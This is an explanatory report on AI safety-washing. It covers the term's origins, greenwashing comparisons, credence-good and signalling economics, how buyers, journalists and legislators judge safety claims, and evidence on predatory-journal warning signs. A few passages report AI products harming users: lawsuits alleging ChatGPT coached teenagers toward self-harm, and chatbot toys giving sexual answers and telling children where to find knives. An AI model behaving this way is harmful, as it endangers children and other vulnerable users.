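# How buyers and policymakers can tell substantive AI safety products from safety-washing

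## What is safety-washing, and what kinds of AI safety product are sold?

Safety-washing is the practice of presenting a product, a company or a piece of research as making artificial intelligence (AI) safer when it does not, or does so far less than claimed. The term is modelled on "greenwashing", which is marketing that makes a company or its products look better for the environment than they are. An AI safety product is anything a company sells or promotes with the claim that it makes an AI system safer or protects the people who use AI, live around it or rely on it. Software filters, weapons scanners, talking toys and corporate announcements can all qualify.

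Most people who buy AI safety products, write about them or legislate on them cannot test them. They judge by what they can see, such as a certificate, a published paper or a test score, but a careless or dishonest seller can often obtain these too.

### Four kinds of product

Filters and monitors check what a user sends to an AI model and what the model sends back. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a well-known one, and its *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* page promises "industry-leading" safeguards that help customers "block up to 88%" of harmful text and images. "Up to" makes 88% a ceiling, so the claim can still be true if a customer's filter stops only half the harmful material. The figure also depends on which harmful items the testers chose.

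Detectors use AI to protect people from threats other than the product's own AI. Examples include a scanner at a school door that looks for guns, software that flags cloned voices on the telephone, and a program that reads pupils' messages for signs of self-harm. Sellers typically claim that the scanner detects guns and lets laptops through. A buyer needs to know both how many guns it misses and how many laptops it stops, because a seller can eliminate either kind of error by increasing the other. For example, a scanner set to ring for every pupil misses no guns but also stops every laptop.

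Consumer products include chatbots for teenagers and toys with a chatbot inside. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, said it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into its product. The company was responding to lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT coaches users, including teenagers, to harm themselves and others. The states also accuse the company of deceiving adults, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). Toys have had some outside testing. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer advocacy group, tested seven for its 2026 holiday report, and two gave sexually explicit answers. One of the two, a $120 stuffed panda, listed ten places in the house to look for knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding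 Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026).

Finally, developers make claims about the model itself or how they build it. One company set out to train models to use every application programming interface (API) in the world, an API being a channel through which one program sends instructions to another. The company called this the "safest path to general intelligence". *Safetywashing*, a 2022 post on LessWrong, a forum whose members have long discussed the dangers of AI, gives this example and proposes the word "safetywashing" for such claims.

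### Where the word comes from

The post opens with the example of Chevron, an oil company that keeps a two-acre butterfly preserve in southern California. Chevron spends little on the preserve's upkeep and many millions on television advertisements that feature it, according to a book that the author warns is hostile to the company. The post argues that AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend, was attracting money and talent, and that the more it attracted, the more people would gain by making their projects look helpful to it. The author guessed that the API project did harm, but admitted to knowing only what the company's website said.

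The post probably spread the term but didn't coin it. A commenter remembered hearing it often among AI ethics researchers in 2018, and the author replied that they had searched before writing the post and found little.

Vaintrob (2023) arrived at the same idea separately in *Beware safety-washing* and added a list of tactics. A company can work on whichever approach to safety is convenient. It can use "safety" to mean something else that the public wants, such as a chatbot that is not hateful. It can set up a safety team, show the team to the press and give it little power. Or it can promote the idea that worries about AI safety are crazy, though this tactic fits the list poorly because it reduces demand for safety work instead of faking it. Vaintrob expected safety-washing to cause confusion and a false sense of security, and to give companies less reason to do real safety work if they can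 win approval with the label. One commenter replied that nobody yet knows what correct safety work is, so people could use the term "safety-washing" to attack anyone who favours a different approach.

The paper *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) later narrowed the term to mean capability gains misrepresented as safety gains. Suppose a developer trains a larger model that does better on nearly every test, including several labelled "safety". The developer then announces progress on safety, although nobody there has worked on safety in particular. The paper supports this concern with a study of how closely safety scores follow general ability. It also draws a comparison with ordinary computing, where people can tell a faster machine from a more secure one. If speed and security always rose together, a manufacturer could present improvements in speed as security research.

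*Safety Washing*, a later paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, uses the term differently, to mean the systematic overestimation of language models' safety by current evaluations. In that sense, safety-washing doesn't require a seller, because an evaluator can overrate a model in good faith. The definition at the start of this section is broader than Ren and colleagues' definition and includes it as a case, but still requires someone to present something as safer than it is.

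*Allbirds' 600% stock surge says a lot* (Dhanorkar, 2026) compares greenwashing with "AI washing", a practice related to safety-washing in which companies oversell the benefits of AI and gloss over its risks. The conditions it lists also apply to safety claims. In the early 2000s every company measured sustainability in its own way, so nobody could compare them. AI similarly had 84 published sets of ethics principles by 2019 and more than 200 by 2023. One AI auditor may run extensive tests while another reads the company's documents and accepts its explanations without checking them. The expected gain from an inflated claim also far exceeds the expected penalty, as it did for green claims until regulators began to impose serious costs, such as the more than $30 billion that Volkswagen lost for cheating on emissions tests.

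The comparison weakens because AI safety has no common unit of measurement. Regulators could catch Volkswagen because they had agreed on what to measure in car exhaust and had instruments to measure it. Even with that advantage, corporate sustainability took more than 25 years, by Dhanorkar's count, to get from a first framework to mandatory standards.

### Four forms of washing

*The Six Sins of Greenwashing* (2007), by the marketing agency TerraChoice, is the best early count of misleading green claims. Research teams recorded 1,753 environmental claims on 1,018 products in six big-box stores and checked them against official guidance on green marketing. The agency's six categories of misleading claims reduce fairly well to four that fit AI safety: false claims, untested claims, true claims about something irrelevant, and true claims about effects too small to matter.

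TerraChoice found false claims on only ten products, under 1% of all claims, and most of them misused the name of a certifier. For instance, several shampoos were labelled "certified organic", but the researchers could find no certificate. A filter vendor that advertises an audit it never had would be making this kind of false claim.

Untested claims were far more common. About 26% of the claims had no supporting evidence either in the shop or on the product's website, such as makers' claims that their lamps were energy-efficient. Another 11% were too vague to test, as "responsible AI" would be. Toys are again the clearest example among AI products. Mortimer (2026), in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, counted at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale in the United Kingdom with no evidence of safety testing. A company that markets a talking rabbit for toddlers is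 implicitly claiming that it is suitable for them.

A claim can also be true but irrelevant. TerraChoice's example is a shaving gel labeled "CFC-free". Lawmakers had banned chlorofluorocarbons, which damage the ozone layer, almost 30 years earlier, so every rival gel was free of them too. Such claims made up 4% of the total. Similarly, if parents are worried about what a talking bear will say to their child, a toymaker could truthfully advertise that its eyes will not come off without addressing that worry.

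The last form is harder to spot because it is based on something real. Chevron's butterflies exist, and the LessWrong post concedes that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably do a little good. It also grants that some of the people who put them up care about the environment. The filters in the two toys that failed PIRG's tests became less reliable as the conversations went on. Such a filter gives some protection to a child who soon gets bored, but much less to one who keeps talking. TerraChoice's largest group, 57% of all claims, belongs mostly here. The agency called it the "hidden trade-off". For example, a paper company truthfully advertises recycled content but leaves out the emissions from its mill, so the buyer judges the whole product by one part.

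Only the false claim necessarily involves a lie. Someone who checked those stores only for lies would have missed more than 99% of what TerraChoice objected to.

TerraChoice may have counted too many products as greenwashing, though. A later edition failed 95% of nearly 5,300 products, and *Is TerraChoice Greenwashing?*, from the sustainability news site Trellis, objected that a company with a valid claim and poor paperwork has deceived nobody. It also pointed out that TerraChoice sells verification services and so profits from concern about greenwashing. Both points are fair. An untested claim may well be true. It becomes washing when the seller presents it as established, and until then the sensible response is to ask for the evidence.

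### Why buyers go by signals

Economists sort goods by when the buyer finds out how good they are. *The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, gives the examples of clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying, and wine, which the shopper learns about by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Car repair is a standard case because even when the car runs afterwards, the owner never learns whether it needed the new part.

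Buyers often cannot tell whether an AI safety product works, even after using it. If a company installs a filter and sees no incidents for a year, the filter may have stopped a hundred attacks, nobody may have attacked, or an attack may have succeeded without anyone noticing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) compares this to aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate either, and notes that buyers who cannot see a risk cannot pay more to avoid it. Buyers could wait and count the failures, but somebody would have to suffer them first, and some may be irreversible.

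Field experiments suggest how sellers use this advantage. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes one in which a patient who needed no treatment visited 180 Swiss dentists. Most were honest, but 50 recommended treatment. In another, more than half of the repairs that car mechanics carried out for undercover customers were unnecessary. *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods* (Chiu and Karni, 2020) derives a market model in which every equilibrium involves some fraud. Sellers of AI safety products have the same opportunity to exploit their advantage, but the rates from the experiments do not carry over, because the dentists and mechanics sold too much, whereas the usual fear about an AI safety product is that it does too little.

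Products can also be credence goods to different degrees. PIRG's testers learned a good deal about the panda by talking to it, and a patient parent could do the same, but no parent can check a large developer's claim about its newest model that way.

Buyers who cannot observe a product's quality look for a signal, a visible feature from which they can infer it. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) worked out when that inference is sound. In his example, an employer cannot tell two groups of workers apart. Workers in one group each produce 1 unit of value, and workers in the other each produce 2. Schooling teaches them nothing useful, and schooling of length *y* costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive workers *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone whose schooling reaches a threshold *y\** and 1 to everyone else.

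A less productive worker stays out of school if 2 − *y\** is less than 1, which means the threshold *y\** is above 1. A more productive worker enrols if 2 − *y\**/2 is more than 1, which means *y\** is below 2. Any threshold between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly. If schooling instead cost both groups *y*, everybody would enrol when the threshold was below 1 and nobody would when it was above 1, so the employer would learn nothing from a diploma at any level. Even an expensive signal doesn't help buyers tell good sellers from bad ones unless it costs the bad sellers more.

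An AI company's public statements are a fair test of the idea. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, found the proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive indication that Anthropic was reining in its own models. A careless company can publish such an essay about as easily as a careful one, so the essay alone doesn't show which kind of company wrote it. Amodei also proposed that the top companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". If a company granted this in earnest, it would help buyers and policymakers tell the difference, because evaluators would find more problems at a careless company. Legum thought it unclear what such access would look like in practice.

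A visible score can mislead in the same way as a statement that is easy to make. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) simulates a market for AI systems that includes bad systems that match the good ones on measurable accuracy but are worse in other respects.

The likelihood ratio puts a number on how much a signal is worth. It is the share of bad products that show the signal, divided by the share of good products that show it. With invented figures:

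- 80 of 100 bad filters and 80 of 100 good ones carry badge A, so its ratio is 80/80 = 1.
- 10 of 100 bad filters and 80 of 100 good ones carry badge B, so its ratio is 10/80 = 0.125.

A buyer learns nothing from badge A and a good deal from badge B. A ratio well above 1 would make the badge a warning. The buyer multiplies the ratio by the odds, before considering the badge, that the product is bad. If half the filters on the market are bad, those odds are 1:1, and badge B lowers them to 1:8. If nine in ten are bad, badge B lowers the odds from 9:1 to 9:8, so the filter is still slightly more likely to be bad than good.

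The same arithmetic applies to TerraChoice's verdicts. TerraChoice found at least one sin in all but one of the 1,018 products it reviewed, so a shopper learns almost nothing about a detergent from hearing that it failed.

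## What do procurement officers, journalists and legislators go by?

A signal can mislead only people who rely on it, so it matters which signals people use. Most of the research consists of interviews, which record what people say they do. A large experiment on state legislators measured what caught their attention, but not what they believed.

### Procurement officers

In *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) describe in detail how public bodies buy AI. Between December 2023 and June 2024 they interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, for 60 to 90 minutes each, and read the procurement handbooks, AI policies and contract templates they could get. They recruited the employees through personal contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities. Even so, five of the seven cities could not build AI tools themselves and had to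 buy them.

In a formal purchase, the city publishes its requirements and vendors send in written proposals. One procurement specialist showed the researchers a past purchase in which ten colleagues scored each vendor from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. They then chose their top three for live demonstrations. The vendor writes the proposal and runs the demonstration, so a good sales team can do well at both stages with a poor product.

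IT staff usually check security, ease of use and fit with the city's other software. They don't typically ask whether the product does what it is meant to do, because buyers of ordinary software assume that the programmers got that right. One city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor.

Some cities ask for more, and several have borrowed questions from a factsheet by the GovAI Coalition, a network of local governments. The factsheet covers what data the vendor trained the system on, how the vendor tested it, how well it scored and what the vendor did about fairness. Many vendors refuse to answer, often citing intellectual property. City employees had tried and failed to get training data, accuracy figures by demographic group, and an answer on whether the vendor would train its models on the city's data.

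The answers vendors do give are hard to use. A privacy specialist whom the researchers call Jennifer said her department asks vendors for their R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, but doesn't know whether the number is good. Vendors also calculate their figures on private datasets, so a city can't compare one vendor's figures with another's.

Cities can test little before they buy. Some run pilots, but they generally have to sign a contract before they can use a paywalled product. Testing is also hard after purchase. When one city wanted to know whether its gunshot detector still worked, the vendor supplied neither results nor advice on how to get them, so the staff invented their own measures. Four of the 19 employees described evaluating products themselves, while seven thought the vendor should do it.

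A vendor's refusal to answer questions can suggest a weak product, because vendors of weak products have more to lose by answering. The signal is imperfect, since vendors of good products have trade secrets too. Still, a full answer comes closer than a demonstration to the kind of signal Spence described, which is harder for bad sellers to send than for good ones. When one vendor told an IT director that basic facts about its model's performance were "proprietary", she cancelled the purchase, as her city's policy allowed. In other cities, the staff who reviewed AI had no power to stop a purchase, and many purchases went ahead although the vendor had failed to meet the city's standards.

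Much of what cities acquire never reaches a reviewer at all. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI tools arrive outside the formal process, though they base this on interviews and did not count purchases. They describe several routes:

- Employees can buy cheap tools with a city purchasing card, or sign up for free ones, without telling anyone.
- Companies and universities donate tools. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a philanthropic gift.
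- A city can "piggyback" on a contract that another government has already negotiated, usually without adding terms of its own.
- Vendors add AI features to software that the city already uses. Several cities struggled to switch such features off, and one stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker.

The exemption for cheap purchases rests on the idea that a low price means a low risk. That holds for pencils, but one employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the company behind it. The exemption also gives a seller whose product would fail a review a reason to offer a free version first. Cities can close this gap by sending even donated products through a central review, as one of the seven does.

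*Spending wisely* (Machirori and Studman, 2024), a study for the British research body the Ada Lovelace Institute, found a similar dependence on sellers in England. It is based on interviews with 29 people from 19 organisations, followed by a workshop with 17 participants. The interviewees included suppliers, regulators and academics as well as people from local government, so the study describes the market as a whole better than it describes any one buyer's habits. Interviewees said that councils often lack the skill to interpret the technical information in a bid, and that they leave suppliers to evaluate their own products after the sale. Some councils also bought AI because they felt pressure to save money and keep up with others.

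Two more signals appear in the English interviews. One is a place on a purchasing framework, a list of approved suppliers from which public bodies can buy. Buyers and suppliers both said it was unclear from the frameworks whether or how anyone had vetted a supplier or its technology, so a council that takes "approved" to mean "tested" may be mistaken. The other signal is popularity. Councils share little information about what they use, and vendors sometimes exploit this by claiming more customers and better results than they have. A buyer could often expose such a claim by phoning the councils concerned.

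The Local Government Association, which represents councils, also says that council staff need more help to question AI companies about their products. Its guide *Responsibly buying AI* draws on both its own survey and Machirori and Studman, so it is only partly independent confirmation. Comparable research on private companies and schools, including the schools that bought Evolv's weapons scanners, is hard to find. No one seems to have tested procurement officers by giving them a mixture of sound and unsound proposals and recording which ones they picked.

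### Journalists

The closest studies of how reporters judge evidence concern health and science journalists. Alice Fleerackers of the University of Amsterdam and her co-authors interviewed 23 of them in six countries about predatory journals, which charge authors fees and claim to peer-review papers but don't do it properly. Most of the 23 were freelancers in the United States with at least ten years' experience, according to *Study sheds light on journalists' knowledge of predatory journals* from The Journalist's Resource.

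Some reporters had never heard of predatory journals and asked the researchers what they were. Most of those who had heard of them thought other reporters might be fooled. They protected themselves by keeping to journals they knew. "I vet research largely by the publication that it's in," one said, adding that trustworthy work would have appeared somewhere better. Others looked for signs of peer review or were wary of journals that charged authors. Some also suspected open-access journals, which are free to read, of being predatory, though many are sound.

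Keeping to famous journals is a decent rule. It screens out nearly all the predatory ones, but it also excludes good research from small or regional journals. A journal's reputation can also become outdated. One participant, a former academic, said that some journals they had trusted five or six years earlier were now drifting towards predatory practices. Prestigious journals also publish flawed papers. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch who took no part in the study, thought journalists would do better to check facts than to worry about which journals deserve the label "predatory".

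The rule is less useful for AI safety, because many claims never appear in a journal. If a company announces a new safeguard on its own website, a reporter has no journal to judge it by. The study also covered only how journalists judge journals, not how they vet individual papers.

Reporters differ a good deal in how much they know about research. In *From impact metrics and open science to communicating research*, Fleerackers, Moorhead and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 health and science journalists about academic disputes over issues such as research integrity and the misuse of metrics. Some understood these disputes critically and in detail, while others were only somewhat aware of them. This variation helps a seller with a weak claim, who can pitch it to many reporters until one publishes it.

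*Disseminating Research News in HCI* (2020) examined how research on human-computer interaction reaches the press and found that interviews frequently shape the story more than the paper or the press release does. Reporters often avoid quotations from press releases, since every other newsroom has them too, and look for fresh, catchy ones in interviews that last from five minutes to over an hour. Some researchers complained that reporters arrived with the story already decided, and one said that an article had dropped all the hedging. This reliance on interviews favors large AI companies, which can offer famous executives and trained spokespeople at short notice.

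Studies of published articles fit this picture. Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* reviews research on AI coverage and concludes that industry sources tend to lead the coverage and that their claims are often reported uncritically. A case study of the *New York Times*, presented in Tech Policy Press' *Interrogating mainstream reporting on artificial intelligence*, found that people from universities and civil society appeared less often than people from industry, and that the paper typically cast them as critics or sceptics whatever they said. Such studies count who appears in print, so they can't show whether the reporter believed the company or quoted it only because it was the subject of the story.

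For *Navigating the AI Hype*, Kuai (2025) interviewed 18 Chinese journalists about how they perceive, use and report on AI. However, there seems to be no study of how reporters decide whether an AI *safety* claim is true, or of how much weight they give to preprints (papers posted online before peer review).

### Legislators and their staff

A state legislator may have to judge an AI company's claims in the same week as a farm bill and a school budget. Nick Hoheisel, a Republican in the Kansas House of Representatives, complained to The Economist (2026) of "a lot of workload and no staff to help you out". He now uses AI for research that used to take hours. Monique Priestley, a Democrat in the Vermont House, uses it to fact-check lobbyists during committee work. This gives a legislator some independence from lobbyists, but an AI model that draws on a company's own web pages may repeat the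 company's claims.

The best-designed study in this group is an experiment, *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*. Working with an AI think tank, the researchers emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices about AI policy. Some offices received a story, some received expert information, and others received only background on the think tank. The stories included Robert Williams's wrongful arrest because of facial recognition and the growing competition between the United States and China. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out a flattering result afterwards.

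The researchers counted an office as engaged if someone there clicked on the story or fact sheet, or signed up for or attended a webinar. According to The Living Library, a story raised engagement by 30% over the background email, and expert information did about as well. In LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024), the researchers add that in both parties, arguments about ethical harm engaged legislators as much as arguments about economic competitiveness.

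A click shows only that someone paid attention, and that person may have been a staff member. Engagement may not lead to agreement. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021), in *When “Tried and True” Advocacy Strategies Backfire*, found that stories could reduce state legislators' support for childcare policies. A seller with a moving anecdote can expect a legislator to open the email, but nobody has measured whether the legislator then believes the product works.

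Testimony gives companies more time to make their case. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed 15 hours of recordings from six US Senate hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024 and grouped the statements by theme. Leach counts ten of sixteen participants as industry representatives, but elsewhere gives the number of witnesses as 21. Some labels are also debatable. Yoshua Bengio, a researcher who had signed a public call to pause AI development, appears under both academia and the tech industry.

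Leach's most useful finding is that senators dropped caveats when they repeated the industry's claims. At the first hearing, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, hoped that AI tools would one day help with climate change and curing cancer, but said that current systems could not yet do so. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. Another of Leach's examples is weaker, because although Senator Cory Booker and an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both said that the AI genie was out of the bottle, Booker said it two hearings earlier and cannot have picked it up from that testimony. These examples concern the benefits of AI. Promises about safety might lose their caveats in the same way, but Leach didn't test that.

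Companies can also submit written evidence to the federal agencies that turn laws into detailed rules. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, collected 2,664 substantial public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, and used language models to extract the sources each one cited. They found no reliable difference between businesses and other commenters in how much they cited their own work, though they had expected businesses to do it more. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

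Preprints made up 42% of citations to research articles, and the share did not differ reliably between types of commenter. Of the individual preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. The authors do not treat peer review as proof of quality. An agency that ignored preprints would also miss a lot in a field that moves this fast. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of those citations went to preprints, compared with 38.5% when universities cited theirs. The business figure comes from only 117 citations, and the authors present it as a lead for further research. Still, it shows how a company can write a paper, post it and cite it to a regulator before any outsider has reviewed it.

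Tran and colleagues measured what commenters submitted but could not determine its effect. They cite a survey of 115 former US Environmental Protection Agency officials, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. They also cite an analysis of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency that cites a company's evidence may be doing so only to protect its rule against a lawsuit.

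Governments also cite preprints. *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research* (2025) gives the example of South Korea's official AI ethics guidelines, which it interprets as a sign of trust in preprints. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that the evidence available to policymakers is skewed, partly because companies choose what to disclose and industry is so closely tied to research. Even a legislator who reads every paper carefully could therefore see a one-sided selection.

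Lobbying is harder to study because much of it happens in private. Bordelon (2023) reported in Politico that software lobbyists were helping to shape California's main AI bill and were already talking to legislators in other states who had not yet introduced any bills. Democrats from several states now run a private group chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", where they share bill language and what they have learned about industry pressure, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026). What trusted colleagues say may therefore be a signal that a seller can't easily produce. These news reports don't show how often a lobbyist's claim or a colleague's warning changes a vote.

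Another possible signal is an AI developer's safety framework, which sets out the dangers the developer will test for and what it will do if it finds them. There seems to be no study of how legislators weigh these documents. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises policymakers to respect industry's expertise but to have third parties verify its safety claims. But looking ahead to 2026, MLex reported that none of the new state chatbot laws required audits or risk assessments, and that lawmakers were moving towards disclosure instead. Disclosure gives the public more statements from sellers, which someone still has to check.

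### What each signal costs a seller

Few of these signals cost a careless seller more than a careful one. The main exceptions are detailed answers to a buyer's questions and publication in a demanding journal. Nobody seems to have measured what the signals cost, so the costs in the table are rough judgements. Evidence that a group uses a signal is "strong" if it comes from an experiment, "moderate" if it comes from interviews in which members of the group, or people who deal with them, describe that use, and "weak" if it is indirect, such as a count of who gets quoted.

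| Group | Signal | Cost to the seller | Evidence that the group relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement officers | Written proposal and live demonstration | Staff time, about the same for good and bad products | Moderate: Johnson and colleagues describe both as part of formal purchasing |
| Procurement officers | Low or zero price | Lost revenue, which later sales may recover | Moderate: price influences the choice and can exempt a purchase from review |
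| Procurement officers | Accuracy figures from the vendor's own data | Low, since the vendor chooses the data | Moderate that cities ask for them; staff struggle to interpret them |
| Procurement officers | Full answers to technical questions | Low for a good product, high for one with something to hide | Moderate: some cities reject vendors that refuse, others buy anyway |
| Procurement officers | Place on a purchasing framework | Paperwork, plus bids large enough to qualify | Moderate that councils buy this way; unknown how far it reassures them |
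| Procurement officers | Claimed use by other councils | Almost nothing if the claim is false | Weak: Machirori and Studman heard that vendors exaggerate, not that buyers believe them |
| Journalists | Well-known journal | High: the work must pass review | Moderate, from 23 interviews, none of them about AI safety claims |
| Journalists | Quotable expert or executive | An hour of that person's time | Moderate for computing research; weak for AI companies |
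| Journalists | Press release or company announcement | A few hours' writing | Weak: published coverage often repeats industry claims |
| Journalists | Preprint | The work of writing it, with no review to pass | No study found |
| Legislators | Story or expert fact sheet | A few hours' writing | Strong for attention, none for belief |
| Legislators | Testimony at a hearing | Preparation, and enough prominence to get invited | Weak: Leach shows senators echoing some claims |
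| Legislators | Contact with lobbyists | Salaries, which large companies can easily afford | Weak: news reports only |
| Legislators | Company safety framework | Low to write, high to follow | No study found |
| Regulators | Research cited in a public comment | Low if the company cites its own preprint | Weak: former officials say they value data, but its effect on AI rules is unknown |

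## Which warning signs held up in studies of predatory journals?

Scientists choosing a journal have much the same problem as buyers of AI safety products. Neither authors nor readers can see whether a journal has its papers competently reviewed, so they rely on outward signs, which predatory journals copy. These journals ask for $500 or $1,000 to review a paper and then "just take the PDF and post it on their website", as the computer scientist Daniel Acuña puts it in University of Colorado Boulder's *New AI tool identifies 1,000 'questionable' scientific journals* (2025). There are thousands of these journals, so researchers were able to compare a large group of them with respectable ones and measure which signs distinguished the two.

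### How each sign scored

Shamseer, Moher and colleagues (2017) made the most detailed comparison, in *Potential predatory and legitimate biomedical journals*. They randomly selected 100 suspected predatory journals from 156 biomedical journals on Beall's List, a public list of "potential, possible, or probable" predatory publishers kept by Jeffrey Beall, a librarian in Denver. They drew 95 open-access journals from PubMed Central, an archive of medical papers, and added five well-known ones by hand. A third group of 100 came from an index of mostly subscription journals for practising doctors. Some websites no longer worked, which left 93 suspected predatory journals, 99 open-access journals and 100 subscription journals. The team recorded 56 items about each, nearly all from the journal's own website.

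The open-access group is the fairer comparison, because most of the suspects also claimed to be open access and charged authors. Spelling and grammar mistakes were found for 61 of 93 suspects (66%) and 6 of 99 open-access journals (6%), so the likelihood ratio is 0.656/0.061, or about 11. The other ratios below are calculated the same way from Shamseer and colleagues' counts.

| Sign | Suspected predatory | Open access | Likelihood ratio |
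|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE) | 14% | 78% | 0.18 |
| Claims an official impact factor | 23% | 38% | 0.59 |
| Names an editor-in-chief | 76% | 83% | 0.92 |
| Says it uses peer review | 96% | 100% | 0.96 |
| Has an ISSN, the serial number for periodicals | 98% | 96% | 1.02 |
| Promises rapid publication | 41% | 16% | 2.5 |
| Has a name close to another journal's | 55% | 17% | 3.2 |
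| Uses a Gmail, Yahoo or similar address | 63% | 10% | 6.4 |
| Has spelling or grammar mistakes on its homepage | 66% | 6% | 11 |
| Shows distorted or apparently unauthorised images | 63% | 5% | 13 |
| Takes manuscripts by email | 70% | 2% | 35 |
| Lists editors apparently without their permission | 73% | 2% | 36 |

An ISSN and a claim of peer review don't help an author identify a predatory journal, because practically every journal has both. An ISSN would even be a slight warning sign if the comparison were with subscription journals, since only 72% of them displayed one. The impact factor, which measures how often other papers cite a journal's articles, is a little more informative. Fewer of the suspected predatory journals claimed one, but those that did claimed a median of 2.96, compared with 1.75 for the open-access journals.

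If one journal in ten is predatory, the odds that a given journal is predatory are 1:9 before an author checks anything. A spelling mistake on the homepage raises them to about 11:9, making the journal slightly more likely to be predatory than not. An editor who never agreed to serve raises them from 1:9 to 4:1. But the absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence. A third of the suspected predatory journals had no spelling mistakes on their homepages, so good spelling lowers the odds only to about 1:25.

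### Weak points in the comparison

The suspects came from Beall's List, and many of the 56 items came from Beall's own criteria for that list. Beall judged journals partly by their websites and editorial boards, so a journal with a sloppy website was more likely to be among the suspects. The ratio of 11 for spelling may therefore partly measure how consistently Beall applied his criteria. The comparison is only partly circular, though. Beall also counted the lack of a named editor or editorial board as a warning sign, yet 76% of the suspects named an editor-in-chief and 65% named a board.

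Recording the data was also difficult, because facts that look simple took a lot of judgement. One assessor did the first pass, and a colleague then audited a random tenth of the sample, about 29 journals. They disagreed at least once on 34 of the 56 items (61%). A single disagreement was enough to count an item, so this doesn't mean that 61% of the entries were wrong. The team responded by having a second person check every journal.

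The item with the highest ratio needed the most judgement. Assessors searched Google for the editor-in-chief and two other people from the journal, and looked for any mention of the journal in their online profiles. They did not contact anyone, so a professor who had agreed to serve but never updated a faculty page could count as listed without permission. The first assessor had also helped select the journals, and so could know which group each one came from. Shamseer and colleagues left the item out of their final list of 13 warning signs because they thought it was too subjective.

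The ratio for listing editors without permission is also imprecise, because only two open-access journals seemed to do this. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9 to about 140, compared with about 5 to 24 for spelling. The intervals overlap, so the study doesn't show which sign was better.

Some signs of a predatory journal are also signs of a journal with little money. Of the suspected predatory journals that gave an address, 75% were in low-income or lower-middle-income countries, compared with 20% of the open-access journals. Shamseer and colleagues note that spelling mistakes may come from translation into English, and that small or new journals may look predatory because they can't afford the usual software. An honest journal in India whose editor uses a Gmail account and has no submission system would show several of the warning signs.

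### Journals that faced a fake paper or a fake editor

Stings avoid much of this trouble because they test what a journal does. In 2013 the journalist John Bohannon submitted a spoof paper about a cancer drug made from lichen to 304 open-access publishers. *Spoof research paper is accepted by 157 journals* (Hawkes, 2013) describes the paper as "full of easily detectable flaws". Of the publishers, 167 were in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), which is meant to list sound journals, 121 were on Beall's List and 16 were on both, according to Retraction Watch's *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013). By the time *Science* printed the story, 157 journals had accepted the paper, 98 had rejected it, 20 were still considering it and 29 seemed to be abandoned. Only 36 of the submissions drew comments that recognised the flaws, and editors accepted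 16 of those anyway.

Among publishers that reached a decision, 82% of those on Beall's List accepted the fake paper, but so did 45% of those in the DOAJ. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Open Access Sting Reveals Deception, Missed Opportunities* (2013) concludes that neither list was accurate and that Beall had falsely accused nearly one publisher in five. That last figure is too harsh on Beall, because a bad journal can still reject one fake paper. The article has a stronger complaint about COPE and the Open Access Scholarly Publishers Association, which both had members that accepted the paper. Many such publishers displayed membership logos on their websites. Shamseer's table treats a mention of COPE as a reassuring sign, and on average it may be, but plainly nobody had checked every member's peer review.

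Critics objected that Bohannon had no control group of subscription journals. In The Scholarly Kitchen's *Post Open Access Sting* (2013), he replied that someone who wants to know how many zebras have a disease doesn't need to test horses. His reply is right for the question he asked, since he had tried to cover every English-language publisher with a fee-charging open-access journal in a suitable field. But his results can't show that open-access journals are worse than others. Journals from Elsevier, Sage and Wolters Kluwer, three large traditional publishers, also accepted his fake paper. Bohannon accepted one criticism, that he had counted all publishers equally. If the ones that failed publish few papers, the harm is smaller than the 157 acceptances suggest.

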